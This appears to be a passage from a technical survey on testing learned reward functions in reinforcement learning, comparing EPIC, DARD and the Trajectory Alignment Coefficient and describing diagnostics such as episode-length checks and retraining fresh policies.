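A policy trained on the original reward falls at the first obstacle, after 60 steps. Its learned return is −11, against an average of −140 for the test trajectories, but its true return is 1 instead of 20. The experimenter then adds 0.2 to every learned reward, which raises the correlation over the 500 trajectories to 0.96. A policy trained on the corrected reward has a true return of 45 and a learned return of 44, so it isn't exploiting a new error. Real models can have several faults, so it is worth repeating the quick tests after each repair.

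### What the Procgen draft settles

Makiievskyi and colleagues ran some of these tests but published few numbers. The most important missing number is accuracy on whole demonstrations, which they planned to measure. Without it, nobody can tell whether their models misordered most demonstrations or whether a few extreme ones made Pearson's coefficient negative. They also computed Spearman's coefficient, but they don't state which of the two was highly negative. Their 500 test demonstrations would rule out chance if each correlation used all of them.

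They report no comparison with episode length, although the saved demonstrations would have been enough to make one. The effect of taking absolute values is consistent with a negative constant, but also with a reward that is negative for most of an episode and rises towards the end. Their U-shaped curves are good evidence that the models rewarded later steps. They didn't score a time-only model, so it is unknown how much of the accuracy came from rewarding later steps.

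The researchers got their clearest result from the test with true snippet labels, which makes the inherited labels a likely cause of the negative correlations. They don't report whether those correlations disappeared in the test, or whether the result held across several seeds. They couldn't split the demonstrations by level because they had only one per level, but they could have split them by how far the policy that produced each one had been trained.

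The draft doesn't show how the learned return changed during training, so it is unclear whether the reward or the reinforcement learning caused the poor policies.

### Potential shaping and EPIC

A negative correlation between returns isn't always a fault. Some changes to a reward function alter the returns but not the best policy, and the best known is potential shaping. Let $\Phi$ give every state a number, its potential. Shaping adds the following to the reward for a step from state $s$ to state $s'$:

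$$\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Over a trajectory the middle terms cancel, leaving $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. In a long discounted episode the first term approaches zero, and the agent can't change the second because it doesn't choose its starting state. But $\Phi(s_0)$ can differ between episodes and distort the correlation. The optimal advantage, where $\Phi = V^*$, is an example. In the section on labellers, it had a correlation of −0.99 with the true return but still led to the right behaviour.

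*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* introduced EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) to compare rewards without this distortion. It first converts each reward function to a canonical form:

$$C(r)(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma r(s', A, S') - r(s, A, S') - \gamma r(S, A, S')\big]$$

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn independently at random. If shaping raises the potential of $s$, the reward $r(s, a, s')$ falls, but the term $-r(s, A, S')$ rises by the same amount.

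For example, suppose states A and B have potentials of 0 and 10, the true reward is zero everywhere, and $\gamma = 1$. The shaped reward is 10 for moving from A to B, −10 for moving back and 0 for staying. If both states are equally likely in the random draws, the canonical reward for moving from A to B is $10 - 5 - 5 - 0 = 0$, as it would be without shaping.

EPIC then computes Pearson's correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical rewards over many transitions and turns it into a distance:

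$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for a perfect positive correlation, about 0.707 for no correlation and 1 for a perfect negative correlation. The larger network of Tien and colleagues had a distance of 0.707 on the policy's data, so its output had no correlation with the true reward there.

In a test where the agent moves along a line, EPIC correctly gave a distance of almost zero between a reward and its shaped version, which have the same best policies. Applying the same distance formula to whole-episode returns gave 0.56, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.37.

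### The choice of transitions

The experimenter has to choose the transitions for the correlation, which EPIC's inventors call the coverage distribution. They built a reward named Mirage to show what a bad choice can do. In a maze, it matches the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it pays more than the goal does:

| Source of the transitions | EPIC distance of Mirage from the true reward |
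|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.017 |
| An expert policy | 0.00005 |
| A mixture of both | 0.397 |

A policy trained on Mirage had a true return of −30.4, while one trained on the true reward had −5.2. Only the mixture of expert and random moves often reached the spot, because the expert moves took the agent around a wall and the random ones took it off course. Even on the mixture, the correlation between whole-episode returns was about 0.94, so a scatter plot of returns would have shown a strong correlation.

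EPIC also comes with a guarantee. If no transition is more than $K$ times as common under the best policies for the two rewards as it is in the coverage distribution, using the learned reward loses at most

$$\frac{16 K \lVert r \rVert_2}{1 - \gamma}\, D$$

of the true return, where $\lVert r \rVert_2$ measures the overall size of the true reward. This limit is loose. Suppose every true reward is 1 or −1, so that its size is 1. No two policies can then differ by more than $2/(1 - \gamma)$, and even with $K = 1$ a distance above 0.125 guarantees nothing.

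*STARC* (2023) proves that no distance of EPIC's kind meets a stricter standard, which requires the loss to be small relative to the differences in return possible in the environment. STARC's own distances meet this standard and also give a lower limit on the loss, according to the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

The more serious limitation here is that EPIC removes constants. A constant $c$ contributes $c + \gamma c - c - \gamma c = 0$ to the canonical reward. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) lists adding a constant among the changes that preserve the best policy. That is true if every episode lasts forever, but not if the agent can end one early. In the constructed runner case, EPIC would have rated the reward as close to the true one. Even if Makiievskyi and colleagues had got EPIC to work with their code, they couldn't have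 used it to find out whether a constant caused their negative correlations.

EPIC can also understate errors that add up across snippets. On single snippets, one version of the warehouse robot's reward had a correlation of 0.93 with the true reward, which is a Pearson distance of only 0.19. When each reward was totaled over 40 snippets, the totals were uncorrelated.

### DARD and impossible transitions

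EPIC's random draws pair states that may never follow each other, such as a household robot on one side of a room and then, a moment later, on the other. A learned reward has had no training on such jumps, so its values there are arbitrary. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, propose DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), which uses a transition model to draw states that could plausibly come next:

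$$C_T(r)(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma r(s', A, S'') - r(s, A, S') - \gamma r(S', A, S'')\big]$$

The model draws $S'$ from what can follow $s$ and $S''$ from what can follow $s'$. The rest of the calculation is the same as in EPIC.

The team tested both distances on the Reacher task, with these results for transitions from random actions:

| Reward function | EPIC | DARD | Return of a policy trained on it |
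|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Correct on possible steps, random on impossible ones | 0.529 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Learned from reward values | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

EPIC rated the reward learned from comparisons as slightly better than the one learned from reward values, although the comparison-based reward led to a much worse policy. DARD ranked them correctly, but a distance of 0.064 corresponds to a correlation of 0.99, and few people would expect a reward that good to produce such a poor policy. DARD is therefore more useful for ranking reward models than for deciding whether one is good enough.

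Wulfe and colleagues also found that DARD works badly when neighbouring steps have almost the same reward, because noise in the model then dominates the comparison. This can happen when the reward is smooth and the time steps are short. Mistakes in the transition model can also make different rewards look equivalent.

### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, the version of Kendall's tau from the first section, compares rankings of whole trajectories, so it is sensitive to constants and accumulated errors. The reference ranking can come from a person instead of a true reward. Muslimani and colleagues prove that in tasks without an end, shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged only if the trajectories in each pair have the same distribution of starting states.

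In their 2025 user study, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners repeatedly chose between two reward functions for a small grid world in which an agent must eat and drink. Everyone saw a ranking of 12 trajectories that stood in for an expert's preferences:

| Help given | Chose the reward with better policies | Workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 |
| Coefficient added | 93% | 1.96 |
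| Coefficient and a plot of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

The ranking came from the task's own performance measure, so it contained no human mistakes. The study also didn't count the time an expert would need to produce a ranking.

In 2026, Muslimani and colleagues gave 11 practitioners a harder job, setting the eight weights of a reward function for landing a spacecraft. Six of them saw the coefficient, and agents trained on their rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the five in the control group. The six also reported a 30% lower workload. This single summary number seems to have helped a great deal, even though the control group could already check the order of each pair from the two returns on the screen. But the size of the benefit is very uncertain, because the standard errors are 18 and 20 percentage points. Both studies also used hand-written rewards,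 whose faults people can often see and correct more easily than those of a neural network.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses the correlation coefficient instead of policy training, partly because the coefficient reflects every trajectory and not only the best ones. This is a drawback when predicting a policy's behaviour, because training pushes the policy toward whatever scores highest.

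Wang, Ou and colleagues argue in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* that pairwise comparisons can't distinguish a very good reward from a fairly good one. They build a series of policies that improves step by step from the rejected behaviour to the preferred one, then use Spearman's coefficient to check whether the reward ranks them in that order. The test doesn't require the true reward, but it assumes that all the preferred trajectories come from one optimal policy, which is a strong assumption for ordinary preference data.

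| Measure | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | True reward, varied transitions | Constants, accumulated errors, behaviour outside the chosen transitions |
| DARD | True reward, transition model | The same faults, and differences hidden by mistakes in the transition model |
| Trajectory Alignment Coefficient | True reward or human ranking of trajectories | Wrong sizes of reward, behaviour absent from the trajectories |

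### When no true reward exists

Some of the tests work without a true reward. An experimenter can plot learned return against episode length, score a time-only model on the labelled pairs, and plot the average learned reward at each step. For the runner, the correlation of −0.98 between learned return and episode length would have been a clear warning, because anyone watching can tell that a runner who lasts longer is usually doing better.

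Running the training code on a task with a known answer also helps. The two EarlyTerm tasks of Freire and colleagues reveal a bias towards long or short episodes, and their NoisyObs task adds 20 random inputs to test whether the method learns to ignore them. When their implementation of preference learning gave very different results from seed to seed, they suspected that the compared trajectories were too alike. Of the three changes they tried, making 10% of the actions random while collecting the trajectories gave the most stable results.

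The nearest substitute for the true return is a person's ranking of whole trajectories. They should start from the same state and differ visibly in behaviour, and they should include long failures and quick successes if the task allows both. In the grid world of the 2025 study, coefficients from 12 trajectories agreed closely with those from 1,200. That may not hold elsewhere, and 12 is few for a test of the sign. If the two rankings of $n$ trajectories are unrelated, Kendall's tau has a standard deviation of

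$$\sqrt{\frac{2(2n + 5)}{9n(n - 1)}}$$

which is 0.22 for 12 trajectories and 0.13 for 30. A tau of −0.4 from 12 trajectories could still be chance, while the same value from 30 almost certainly isn't.

The last resort is to train new policies from scratch on the frozen reward and have people judge them. McKinney and colleagues trained five new policies on each of ten reward models per setting, which guards against one lucky or unlucky run. The experimenter also has to check the learned return, because if it is low, the training failed and the result reveals little about the reward. Testing only the policy that was trained together with the reward model isn't enough. In the maze experiments in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, such policies scored about −5 with two rewards learned by imitation, while new policies trained on the same rewards scored −27 and −31.

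Good behaviour from a new policy doesn't prove that the reward is right either. Suppose people prefer outcome A to B and B to C, but the model ranks A first, C second and B third. The agent goes to A under either ranking, so the mistake appears only when something blocks the way to A and the agent heads for C. An experimenter can look for such mistakes by changing the environment before retraining, for example by moving a wall in a maze.
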